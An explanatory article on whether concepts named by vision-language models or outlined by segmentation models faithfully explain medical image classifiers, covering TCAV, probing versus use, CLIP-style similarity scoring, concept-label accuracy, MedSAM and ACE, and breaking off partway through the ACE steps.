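# Whether language-derived concepts faithfully explain medical image classifiers

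## What it means for a concept to explain a diagnosis

A medical image classifier takes a picture, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and returns a score for each of several possible diagnoses. Most are deep neural networks, whose numerical settings (weights) come from training on labelled images rather than from rules written by a doctor. The scores can be accurate even when nobody can say what they are based on. Concept-based explanation tries to describe that basis in words. A concept here is a property of an image that people can name or recognise, such as a type of lesion, a colour or an anatomical structure. For example, an explanation might trace a diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which diabetes damages the retina, to "exudate", the yellowish deposits that leaking blood vessels leave.

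Vision-language models (VLMs), which are trained on images and text together, can score how well a phrase fits an image without a doctor having to annotate anything. But the VLM and the diagnostic classifier are usually separate programs, so a phrase that the VLM assigns to an image describes the image, not necessarily the grounds for the classifier's score. Determining whether it also describes those grounds requires some knowledge of how the classifier produces the score.

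### From image to class score

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, describe the usual arrangement. The network has two parts. The encoder, often called the backbone, passes the image through many layers and ends with a list of numbers, the activations. In DenseNet-121, a design common in chest X-ray research, that list has 1,024 entries. The head is the final layer. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products, once for each class:

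score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are the head's weights for that class, and b is a constant. Another function can turn the score into a number between zero and one.

In many networks the encoder first produces a grid, with a separate set of activations for each region of the image. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, write this step as Z = f(X), where X is the image and f the encoder. The network then averages Z over the grid to get the pooled activations A, and the head g computes the scores g(A). The head therefore receives each feature's average strength across the image, but not its position. The 1,024 numbers it receives also have no labels, such as "exudate" or "optic disc", to identify the features.

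### Heatmaps and the turn to concepts

For years the standard way to explain such a score was a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the regions of the image that most influenced the output. On a retinal photograph, one highlighted patch may cover an exudate, a blood vessel and a strip of the camera's border, and the map does not show which of them influenced the score. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives an extreme case, a photograph whose heatmap for "Siberian husky" is essentially the same as its heatmap for "transverse flute". According to *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a paper on debugging medical imaging models, heatmaps also change with the network's architecture and with minor changes to the input.

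*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) tested how much people learn from heatmaps. The researchers trained networks on pictures with a caption printed in the image, so each network could rely on the caption, the pictured object, or both. Each network's performance on pictures without captions then showed approximately which of the two it relied on. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps from these networks and rated how important the object and the caption had been. Their ratings gave the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

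The same paper introduced the method that started most later work on concepts, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). An analyst collects images that show a concept, say stripes, and a set of random images, and runs both through the trained network. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The vector at right angles to the boundary between them is the concept direction: moving the activations along it makes them more like those of striped images. Next comes the question of use. For each image of a class, TCAV computes the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move a little way in the concept direction v:

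S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) are the activations at the chosen layer and h is the rest of the network up to the class score. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. Since any set of images yields some direction, even a random one, Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and kept only concepts whose scores differed consistently from 0.5.

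The medical example in the TCAV paper was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 (none) to 4 (proliferative, the most severe). For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors associate with that grade and low for an irrelevant sign. For grade 1, scores were high for microaneurysms, which are typical of mild disease, but also for a kind of aneurysm labelled HMA, which doctors associate with a higher grade. This is consistent with the network often grading mild cases as moderate. The doctor who advised the team said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at grade 1.

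TCAV is still used on retinal images. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) applied it to grading again, with 20 sets of negative examples for each concept to check against chance results. More recent versions take the concept examples from a VLM. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) replaces the hand-picked images with the similarity between a VLM's encoding of an image and its encoding of a phrase, then finds the concept direction by regression on another model's activations.

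### Faithful and plausible explanations

Explanations in words are easier to read and believe than heatmaps. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Researchers often conflate the two. A text generator trained on doctors' explanations would produce plausible text about any diagnosis, but the text might have nothing to do with the classifier.

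Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Reference answers supplied by people cannot measure it either, they argue, because these record what the model should have done, and an explanation must also cover the model's mistakes. Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and perform better, but the highlights would reflect nothing in the model's reasoning.

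By this standard, the grade 4 result in the TCAV paper is weak support for the method, since a procedure that only repeated textbook knowledge would have produced the same result. The grade 1 result is better evidence because it went against the doctor's expectations and matched an error the network made.

Jacovi and Goldberg also propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, instead of simply whether it is faithful. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so there will always be some input on which it fails. Six years later, there is still no agreed scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess faithfulness through stand-in measures with different assumptions, and that the conclusions can vary across tasks and models. A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore means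 little unless the reader knows which test the explanation passed.

### Present, encoded, used

When someone says that a classifier diagnosed retinopathy "because of the exudate", they may be making any of three claims:

- There is an exudate in the image.
- The classifier encodes it, meaning that its activations carry information about whether an exudate is there.
- The output depends on it, meaning that the score would change if that information changed.

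An eye specialist can check the claim about the image without access to the classifier. To test the claim about encoding, researchers must train a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from the activations. To test the claim about dependence, they must alter the image or the activations and see whether the score changes.

These claims can differ greatly, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier of fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye, has just two activations. One responds to exudates and the other to a dark border that a certain camera leaves around the picture. For one patient, the exudate activation is 2 and the border activation is 1. The head's weights for "retinopathy" are 0.1 for the exudate activation and 3 for the border activation, with no constant term.

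| | Exudate activation × weight | Border activation × weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3.2 |
| Exudate removed | 0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Border removed | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The exudate is in the image, and the classifier encodes it with an activation twice as large as the border's. A VLM that labelled this image "exudate" would be correct, and an eye specialist would accept the label as a reason for the diagnosis. But the exudate accounts for only about 6% of the score. If the classifier reports retinopathy at any score above 1, the diagnosis stays the same when the exudate is deleted and reverses when the border is deleted. The border is a shortcut, a feature that predicted the label in the training images without being a sign of disease, and real classifiers also learn shortcuts.

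The example also shows a limit of TCAV. With a head this simple, the rate of change along each concept direction is the concept's weight, 0.1 for the exudate and 3 for the border. Both rates are positive for every image, and the TCAV score depends only on their sign, so both concepts would get the maximum score of 1. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the sensitivity instead, which is necessary for measuring how much a concept matters.

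Real classifiers show the same gaps, though rarely as clearly. Information in an image can be largely missing from the activations. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, a network trained to estimate age from chest X-rays was off by 6.4 years on average. The researchers then froze the encoders of three disease classifiers and trained models to predict age from the encoders' outputs. These models were off by 11.3 to 11.9 years, not much better than the 13.6 years from always guessing the average age. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* found a milder version of this result in mammograms. A dedicated network predicted patients' self-reported race with an AUROC of 95% (a measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect), compared with 79 to 83% for networks built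 on the encoders of breast-density classifiers.

The difference between encoding a concept and using it matters especially for concept explanations, because a successful probe is easily mistaken for proof of use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a simple counterexample. A network receives three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three internal values, i + j, i + j + k, and k, with output weights of 0, 1 and 0. A probe recovers i + j perfectly from the first unit and k perfectly from the third, but neither unit affects the output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could also recover properties from trained language models that the task did not require. A sufficiently flexible probe can even score well by exploiting noise, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), so a high score may not show that the concept is encoded at all.

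Glocker and colleagues trained new heads to predict patients' race from the frozen encoder of a chest X-ray disease classifier. The AUROC was 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the group. An encoder trained only on everyday photographs did about as well (0.77 to 0.79), and one with random weights still reached 0.67 to 0.75, so the first result alone doesn't show that the disease classifier had learned to recognise race or was using it. They conclude that being able to predict an attribute from a classifier's encoder is necessary, but far from sufficient, to show that the classifier uses that attribute.

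One way to test whether a classifier uses a piece of information is to remove it and measure how much performance falls, an approach that *Amnesic Probing* (2020) developed for language models. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to six frozen encoders, using 230,697 X-rays. For each patient characteristic, the study removed the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic, then retrained a simple classifier for each of ten findings. Sex was the most strongly encoded characteristic, with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the classifiers' AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was less strongly encoded (0.774), but removing it lowered their AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 characteristics.

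The result for sex is limited because the removal was linear, and a more flexible probe could still recover sex from what remained. New classifiers were also trained after each removal, so the experiment measures whether prediction needs the information, which is slightly different from whether a particular deployed head uses it. The heart failure result is open to another doubt, because removing heart failure may also remove traces of fluid or an enlarged heart that the classifier uses in their own right. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* points out that a property is unnecessary if accuracy does not fall after its removal, but a drop in accuracy does not show that the property is important.

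### Which model is the explanation about?

Even a well-tested explanation can explain the wrong model. In work on medical concepts, the model being explained may be a frozen classifier, a new classifier built on concepts, or the vision-language model (VLM) itself.

A frozen classifier is a trained diagnostic model whose weights researchers don't change while studying it. This case matters to a hospital that already runs the model. TCAV works on frozen classifiers, and so does the method of Akash and colleagues, which leaves both the encoder and the head unchanged.

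A concept bottleneck model is designed to predict named concepts first and then compute the diagnosis from them. But building one onto an existing encoder means replacing the head, so the explained model is no longer the deployed one, as Akash and colleagues observe. The explanation needs testing in any case. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs verifying, and Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, make a similar point about networks that generate explanations along with their predictions.

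When a VLM gives the diagnosis itself, the VLM is the model to be explained. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, asked several VLMs whether a finding was present in a chest X-ray. They then hid the image one patch at a time to see which patches changed the answer, and compared these with the models' attention heatmaps. For three versions of MedGemma, a medical VLM, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.05 to −0.17), so the heatmaps did not show which regions affected the answer. Another VLM, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Two conventional chest X-ray classifiers did better on a related test, where their heatmaps matched radiologists' outlines more closely than shuffled maps did on every measure, so the VLM results are not grounds for rejecting the classifiers' heatmaps.

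The opposite mistake, treating evidence about another model as evidence about the classifier, is harder to notice. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "faithfulness" for tests on retinal images that measure the concept responses of a VLM and of MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images. A good result supports the concept outputs of those two systems, but does not show whether a separate retinopathy classifier used the same concepts. In the invented example above, the VLM's "exudate" label could pass every such test, and a new classifier built on that label might grade retinopathy well, while the original classifier still scored patients by the border of the photograph.

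## How vision-language models label medical images with concepts

A VLM labels a medical image by selecting from a list of phrases called the concept vocabulary. It can label a retinal photograph "exudate" only if that phrase is on the list. The selected phrase, usually with a score, is called a semantic concept label. Errors can enter at any step, from writing the list to converting the VLM's output into a yes or no.

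### Where the vocabulary comes from

The quickest way to write the list of concepts is to ask a large language model. In *Interpretable Few-Shot Retinal Disease Diagnosis with Concept-Guided Prompting of Vision-Language Models*, Mehta, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this for retinal diseases with GPT-3.5. One prompt asked for the concepts that characterise a named disease, and another asked how a photograph of that disease differs from a normal one. The researchers ran each prompt twice, kept the concepts that recurred and had ophthalmologists check the result. For asteroid hyalosis, in which calcium deposits float in the gel that fills the eye, this process kept calcium deposits, vitreous opacities and asteroid bodies but removed "shadowing". The finished lists had 77 concepts for 29 diseases in the team's own dataset and 119 concepts for 46 diseases in the public RFMiD dataset. The ophthalmologists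 confirmed that the concepts suit the diseases, but this does not establish whether they appear in a given patient's image.

Hospitals already have many descriptions in their radiology reports. For the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert, a program used report text to label each of 14 conditions as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. A small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on the left and a large one on the right get the same label under this scheme. *NAST* (Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti, 2026) uses a finer scheme for chest X-rays, turning annotations from reports into facts that record the condition, whether it is present, its location and its severity. *Medical Vision-Language Models*, a review by Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), describes another system that extracts clinical descriptors and anatomical locations from reports.

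Some specialties already have standard terms. BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting standard for breast imaging, prescribes words for the shape and margin of a mass, such as "irregular" and "spiculated". Dermatologists have a seven-point checklist for melanoma, which is the source of the concepts in Derm7pt, a dataset researchers often use to test concept labels. Lists like these are short, and doctors already know what the words mean.

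The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) is much broader. It links synonyms from several medical dictionaries through shared identifier codes, so different names for one finding count as one concept. Nie, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training*, used UMLS to build the training data for a VLM called ConceptCLIP. They collected 23 million figures and captions from 6.2 million open-access articles. A program matched the medical terms in each caption to UMLS entries, and a language model then checked that each concept fitted the caption. This produced 23 million triplets of image, text and concepts. The matching step reached 95% precision on the team's internal check, but this measures only how well the concepts match the captions. The pipeline would still keep a finding that a caption mentions but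 the figure does not show.

The choice of concept list limits what any later explanation can contain. Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2024), in *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust*, give several lists for skin lesions. The list they used for MONET, a dermatology VLM, has ten short entries, including "asymmetry", "blue" and "tiny". The list for another dataset, HAM10000, includes "thick reticular or branched lines" but also "melanoma simulator", which is a judgement about the diagnosis rather than a visible property. A VLM can score both phrases, and the scores don't show that the second is a poor choice of concept.

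### Scoring phrases by similarity

Many concept labels come from CLIP-style models (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining). OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce lists of numbers of the same length.

Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025), in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, describe the training procedure they used to adapt a chest X-ray model. Each training step takes a batch of N images and their N captions. The encoders convert each image and caption to a list of numbers, and the program computes the similarity of every image to every caption, giving an N × N table. Training adjusts the weights so that the values on the diagonal, which belong to the true pairs, rise relative to all the others.

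This procedure needs no concept annotations, so it can use millions of images. But if two patients in a batch both have a pleural effusion, training treats the second patient's caption as a mismatch for the first patient's image, even though the caption may describe that image well.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. For an image list u and a text list v,

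cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. The value is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. To turn the similarities s₁ to sₙ of n phrases into shares, the usual tool is the softmax:

share of phrase i = exp(sᵢ/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ)]

The constant τ is called the temperature. With τ = 0.01, dividing by τ is the same as multiplying by 100. Here is an invented example with a retinal photograph and three phrases for pale or yellowish spots:

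| Phrase | Similarity | Similarity × 100 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exudate | 0.31 | 31 | 0.88 |
| Drusen | 0.29 | 29 | 0.12 |
| Cotton wool spot | 0.24 | 24 | 0.001 |

The similarity for "exudate" is only 0.02 higher than for "drusen", but the multiplication increases the gap to 2. Since exp(2) is about 7.4, "exudate" gets a share more than seven times as large. At a temperature of 0.07, which Vu and Sheshappanavar used in part of their training, the same similarities would give shares of about 0.47, 0.35 and 0.17. Because the shares change with the temperature even when the image and phrases stay the same, the 0.88 should not be read as an 88% chance that the patient has exudates.

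The shares also sum to one even if no phrase fits. If the photograph were badly out of focus and all three similarities fell by 0.2, to 0.11, 0.09 and 0.04, the shares would stay the same, because the softmax depends only on the differences between similarities. Adding "hard exudate" to the list, with a similarity of 0.33, would reduce the share of "exudate" from 0.88 to 0.12, although the two phrases describe nearly the same thing.

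Since an image can show several concepts at once, researchers often assess each concept separately instead of choosing the best match from the whole vocabulary. Patrício, Teixeira and Neves compared each concept's similarity to the image with a threshold, which allows any number of labels, including none. Nie and colleagues wrote positive and negative prompts for each concept and chose the one more similar to the image. However, a threshold that suits one phrase may be too high or too low for another, and comparing prompts works only if the text encoder can distinguish the positive from the negative.

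### Medical models of the CLIP type

General web data contain few medical images with precise descriptions, so developers have applied CLIP's training method to pairs of medical images and text. BiomedCLIP was trained on 15 million such pairs from scientific articles. In dermatology, the best-known early model was MONET, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. Its developers continued CLIP's training with over 100,000 skin images and text from the medical literature. MONET could then score skin images for dermatological terms without needing images annotated with those terms.

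MONET now has larger competitors. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions DermLIP, another dermatology model, trained on more than a million image-text pairs. Other developers have covered more than one specialty. Google, for example, trained MedSigLIP, the image encoder inside its generative model MedGemma, on chest X-rays, skin photographs, eye images and tissue slides.

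ConceptCLIP also covers many kinds of imaging, but it is trained differently. Ordinary CLIP training compares a whole image with a whole caption, so a few tiny microaneurysms may have little influence on the result. ConceptCLIP adds what Nie and colleagues call region-concept alignment. The image encoder produces a list of numbers for each patch of the image, and the text encoder produces one for each word. Averaging the lists for the words in a UMLS concept gives one list for the concept. Training finds the patch most similar to each concept in the caption, then raises these similarities when the image and caption belong together and lowers them when they don't. To label a new image, ConceptCLIP combines the whole-image score with a score based on the patches that best match the concept.

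This method is practical for 23 million images because nobody has to outline lesions by hand. But some patch is always the most similar, even when the concept is absent. SmartX Lab's *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision–Language Pre-training* acknowledges that the method may sometimes focus on artefacts or noise. It is a summary by ConceptCLIP's developers of the version published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026.

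### Asking a model whether a concept is present

Generative VLMs, such as LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and MedGemma, produce text instead of a similarity score. Free-form image descriptions are hard to compare with a fixed vocabulary, so researchers use structured prompts. *CBVLM* (Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate question for each concept. Each prompt contains a short description of the concept, written by ChatGPT, followed by two options, present and absent, and an instruction to choose one without adding anything.

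Models don't always answer as instructed, so a program searches the reply for the letter of an option. If it finds none, a second language model tries to match the reply to one of the options. If that fails too, the answer counts as unknown. The researchers could have picked the option whose letter was most probable as the first token of the reply, but earlier work had found that this option often differs from the answer the model then writes. Their method therefore gives a yes or no without a score, so a doctor cannot tell a clear case from a borderline one.

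CBVLM can also add up to four solved examples to the prompt. It chooses the training images most similar to the new one and includes their correct concept labels. The VLM's weights stay the same, but the system needs some annotated images. Asking about each concept separately also becomes burdensome with a long vocabulary, since 77 retinal concepts would take 77 questions per photograph.

### Agreement with expert annotation

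Nie and colleagues compared ConceptCLIP with four other models on datasets that had concept annotations. Three were general or biomedical CLIP-type models, and the fourth was trained on general images. None of the models had been trained on these datasets. According to SmartX Lab, the test covered 5,901 images and 53 concepts. The table gives the AUROC for three of the models, in percent and averaged over the concepts in each dataset.

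| Dataset | CLIP | BiomedCLIP | ConceptCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt (skin lesions) | 53.6 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| SkinCon (skin photographs) | 63.9 | 68.9 | 72.2 |
| WBCAtt (white blood cells) | 56.3 | 52.4 | 60.6 |
| BrEaST (breast ultrasound) | 45.3 | 54.3 | 66.2 |
| LUNA16 (chest CT) | 51.6 | 55.0 | 59.0 |
| Average | 54.1 | 59.2 | 65.3 |

ConceptCLIP did best on every dataset, but its average was only 65.3, which means it would score an image with a concept above one without it about two times out of three. On chest CT it was not far above chance.

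The same model did far better at matching images to captions. The caption it ranked first, out of more than 9,000, was the correct one 83% of the time. A caption often indicates the type of scan and the part of the body, which may be enough to identify the right one. Concept explanations rely on the model's ability to make harder judgments, such as whether a nodule has a particular texture.

CBVLM's results look better, partly because the prompts included solved examples. Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of present concepts the model finds and the share of absent concepts it correctly reports as absent. Guessing gives 50%. They also reported F1, which combines the first of these rates with the share of the model's positive labels that are right. The last column shows the better of two comparison models trained on concept annotations.

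| Dataset | Concepts | CBVLM balanced accuracy | CBVLM F1 | Trained model, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt (skin lesions) | 5 | 70.2 | 59.6 | 75.7 |
| SkinCon (skin photographs) | 22 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 72.8 |
| CORDA (chest X-rays) | 11 | 81.4 | 64.3 | 76.2 |
| DDR (retinal photographs) | 4 | 82.7 | 75.7 | 76.6 |

Each row shows the best result among twelve VLMs given different numbers of examples, so a hospital that chose one VLM in advance should expect worse results. The chest X-ray row compares the VLMs with a model trained on CheXpert, not with experts, because that model produced the reference labels for CORDA.

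Surprisingly, the best VLM for skin lesions in Derm7pt was CheXagent, which its developers built for chest X-rays. One possible reason is that it relied heavily on the solved examples, which show the most similar training images with their correct labels. A system that simply copied those labels might also score well. The comparison did not include such a system, so the results cannot show whether the VLMs recognised the concepts or copied the labels.

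Balanced accuracy can also make labels seem more reliable than they are. Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 1,000 images, and a VLM gets 80% of both the present and the absent cases right. It will label the concept as present in 80 images that have it and 180 that don't. Its balanced accuracy is 80%, close to the SkinCon result, but fewer than a third of its positive labels are correct. This is why the F1 values in the table are much lower, and it matters to a doctor who reads "ulcer" in an explanation and wants to know if there is one.

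VLMs detect some concepts much less accurately than others, and average scores don't show this. In CORDA, the concept "pleural other" appears in only four images, and none of the VLMs ever detected it correctly. They also had persistent trouble with "atelectasis" (partial collapse of a lung) and "lung lesion". Studies often exclude the rarest concepts. SkinCon has 48 concepts, but the CBVLM study dropped 26 of them because each appeared in fewer than 50 images. *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) kept 18, after removing those with no annotation in more than 99% of images. The published accuracy therefore applies mainly to common concepts, although a rare sign may be what identifies a rare disease.

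The evidence on MedGemma's concept labels is weaker. Wang and colleagues asked the model to describe skin lesions by site, type, border, colour and texture, and then to score its own descriptions against the images. Most scores were four or five out of five. An error that produced a wrong description could easily also produce a favourable score, so these scores are weak evidence of agreement with dermatologists.

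### Where the labels go wrong

VLMs are better at naming a condition than at describing it precisely. Abbasi and colleagues tested this by having models choose the one correct description of a chest X-ray from five to seven options. Each wrong option differed from the correct one in a single respect: the condition's presence, location or severity. Guessing would succeed 14 to 20% of the time. The original CLIP chose correctly in 24.6% of cases, while the biomedical versions PubMedCLIP and BiomedCLIP did so in 35.8% and 46.5%. After additional training on such distinctions, BiomedCLIP reached 52.7%.

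Skin lesions pose a similar problem, since diagnosing melanoma often depends on whether a pigment network is typical or atypical, not just whether one exists. Derm7pt has three options for some of its concepts, and it was the only dataset on which CBVLM did worse than a model trained on concept annotations. Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues suggest that the extra option may be the reason.

Negation causes errors even when the finding is simple. Captions mostly describe what is there, so a CLIP-type model is trained on few examples of "no" and "without". *NAST* isolates this weakness in a test with 6,965 chest X-ray studies. Each question has two versions with the same clinical meaning, such as "no cardiomegaly" and "normal heart size", and two radiologists reviewed the wording. All seven medical VLMs tested did worse on the negated version. For the original CLIP, the gap was 15.4 percentage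 points. The additional training the paper proposes reduced it to 2.8.

Larger models still handle negation poorly. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) found that CLIP models answered at most 39% of four-option questions correctly, and that increasing the image encoder from 86 million to 632 million parameters did not help. In a small test by Vu and Sheshappanavar with 70 chest X-rays, a search for images without pleural effusion often returned images with it. "Pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion" share most of their words, and the text encoder gave them similar vectors. This is a particular risk when a program chooses a label by comparing a positive prompt with its negation. If the image is almost equally similar to both prompts, a tiny difference determines the label, and the softmax can make that label look certain.

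The negation test also tests wording, since both versions describe the same state of the patient. Wang and colleagues measured how changing the prompt affected MedGemma's diagnoses of the same images of skin disease. Given only the disease names, it correctly diagnosed 46.2% of images in the PAD-UFES-20 dataset. Adding a correct visual description of each disease raised this to 52.2%. Adding general dermatology text of the same length lowered it to 36.4%, and attaching the descriptions to the wrong diseases lowered it to 15.6%. Wording might affect concept labels less than diagnoses, but CBVLM also puts a generated description before every question, so an error in that description could affect every image it labels.

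Another source of error is that a report describes a whole study, while a VLM usually labels one image. A chest X-ray study may include a frontal and a side view, and a small effusion can be visible only from the side. Vu and Sheshappanavar kept only the frontal images for their experiment, and Abbasi and colleagues also used frontal X-rays with labels from reports. If a report mentions an effusion that only the side view shows, the frontal image still gets a positive label. A VLM trained on such pairs learns to predict what the report contains, and such predictions are scored as correct when the test labels also come from reports. To measure this error, radiologists would have to relabel each frontal image without seeing the report or the other view.

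The most serious problem for explanations arises when the VLM infers a concept from the likely disease instead of from what the image shows. Wang and colleagues showed MedGemma a skin image of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. It diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and described a "pearly or waxy" lesion, which is typical of that cancer but was not in the image. They then covered the lesion in 200 images. MedGemma still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma. When prompted to describe the visible features before deciding, it declined to diagnose in 72% of cases, up from 12%. This experiment counted diagnoses, not concept labels, but in one masked example MedGemma gave the same explanation as for a visible lesion. LLaVA-RAD seems to have the same weakness, since its answers about chest X-rays hardly ever changed when Sadanandan and Behzadan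 removed the image.

Some training methods encourage models to report findings that usually accompany a disease, even when the image doesn't show them. Mehta and colleagues had disease labels for their retinal photographs but no annotation of what was visible in each one. They therefore assigned concepts by disease, labelling every photograph with diabetic retinopathy as showing microaneurysms, hard exudates and haemorrhages. Early retinopathy often shows only microaneurysms, but a model trained on these labels learns to report exudates as well. If the test labels are also assigned by disease, those reports will count as correct. A simple check would be to cover the exudates in a photograph and see whether the model still reports them.

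Imperfect labels may still be useful to doctors. SmartX Lab describes a study in which eight clinicians assessed cases before and after seeing ConceptCLIP's concept explanations, for a total of 252 assessments. Their accuracy in identifying findings rose from 68.1% to 76.2%, though some of the gain may come from looking at the same case twice. Like the comparisons with expert annotation, this result concerns what the image shows. A VLM's label depends only on the image, the phrases and the VLM. If a hospital replaced its retinopathy classifier, every label would stay the same, so even perfectly accurate labels could not explain why the old and new classifiers disagreed about a patient.

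## How segmentation produces visual concepts

A segmentation model outlines part of an image instead of choosing a phrase to describe the whole image. It outputs a mask, which marks the pixels inside the outline. The outlined region, or a group of similar regions, is a visual concept and doesn't need a name.

### From a box to a mask

Most of this work builds on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023. *Enhancing Skin Disease Diagnosis* (2024), which uses SAM to discover concepts in skin images, reports that SAM was trained on over a billion masks from 11 million images. SAM outlines whatever a user points to, but it struggles with lesions that have faint edges. Ma, He and colleagues (2024), in *Segment anything in medical images*, therefore collected 1.57 million pairs of medical images and expert masks and trained SAM further on 80% of them to produce MedSAM.

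MedSAM takes an image and a box drawn around the target. An image encoder turns the image, scaled to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, into a 64 × 64 grid of activations. A prompt encoder turns each of two corners of the box into a list of 256 numbers. A decoder combines both outputs to give each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and also returns a confidence score. Pixels above a cut-off, usually 0.5, make up the mask.

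The box gives MedSAM the target's location and rough size, but not its identity. *Few Exemplar-Based General Medical Image Segmentation via Domain-Aware Selective Adaptation* (2024) criticizes most medical versions of SAM for relying on boxes that users draw or researchers derive from expert annotations, because this assumes that somebody has already found the lesion. It argues for a box almost as large as the image, which reveals almost nothing about the target's location or size. A good mask produced from a tight box shows only that MedSAM can trace an exudate once it has been given the location.

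Boxes also work poorly for some structures. In a retinal photograph, the arteries and veins spread across the same area, so the same box contains both. Ma and colleagues left branching structures and very small targets out of their training data, but both matter in the retina, where vessels branch and microaneurysms are tiny.

### From a mask to a concept

Suppose a doctor draws a box around a yellowish patch in a retinal photograph, and MedSAM returns a mask of 2,000 pixels. The mask covers 0.19% of the scaled image. A program can reduce its location to a centre point or to a distance from the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. The area, location and confidence score form a record that a program can compare across patients. Mollapour and colleagues represent lesions, vessels and the optic disc in much the same way, with a mask, a region and a response score for each.

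In the original SAM, the confidence score estimates how well the mask fits an object, not the probability that the object is an exudate. MedSAM's training boxes all came from expert outlines, with shifts of up to 20 pixels, so every box contained something to outline. A high score for a box around healthy retina would therefore be weak evidence of a lesion.

The location and area are easier to check, because an expert can outline the same patch by hand. The usual measure of agreement is the Dice score:

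Dice = 2 × overlap / (area of mask + area of expert outline)

The Dice score measures how well a mask overlaps an expert's outline, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If the mask covers 2,000 pixels, the outline covers 1,600, and they share 1,440, the score is 2 × 1,440 / (2,000 + 1,600) = 0.8. Ma and colleagues report a median score of 0.878 for cancer of the nasopharynx (the upper throat) on data not used to train MedSAM. A semantic label can't be checked for position in this way, because "exudate" is correct wherever the exudate lies in the photograph.

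### Discovering concepts without names

MedSAM needs a person to choose the target. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, developed a method that needs neither boxes nor names. Their method, ACE, looks for patterns that recur across images of one class and matter to a particular classifier. They tested it on Inception-V3, a network that sorts everyday photographs into 1,000 classes. It works in four steps:

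1. A program cuts 50 images of the class into patches of similar colour and texture. It does this three times per image, aiming for 15, 50 and 80 patches, so that it captures textures, parts and whole objects. This gives about 7,250 segments.
2. The program enlarges each segment to the classifier's input size, fills the space around it with grey, and runs it through the classifier up to a late layer. The activations there are the segment's embedding.
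3. A clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings into 25 groups. The program keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each group, then discards groups that are small or come from only a few images.
4. Each remaining group serves as a set of concept examples for TCAV, which measures how often moving the activations towards the concept raises the class score.

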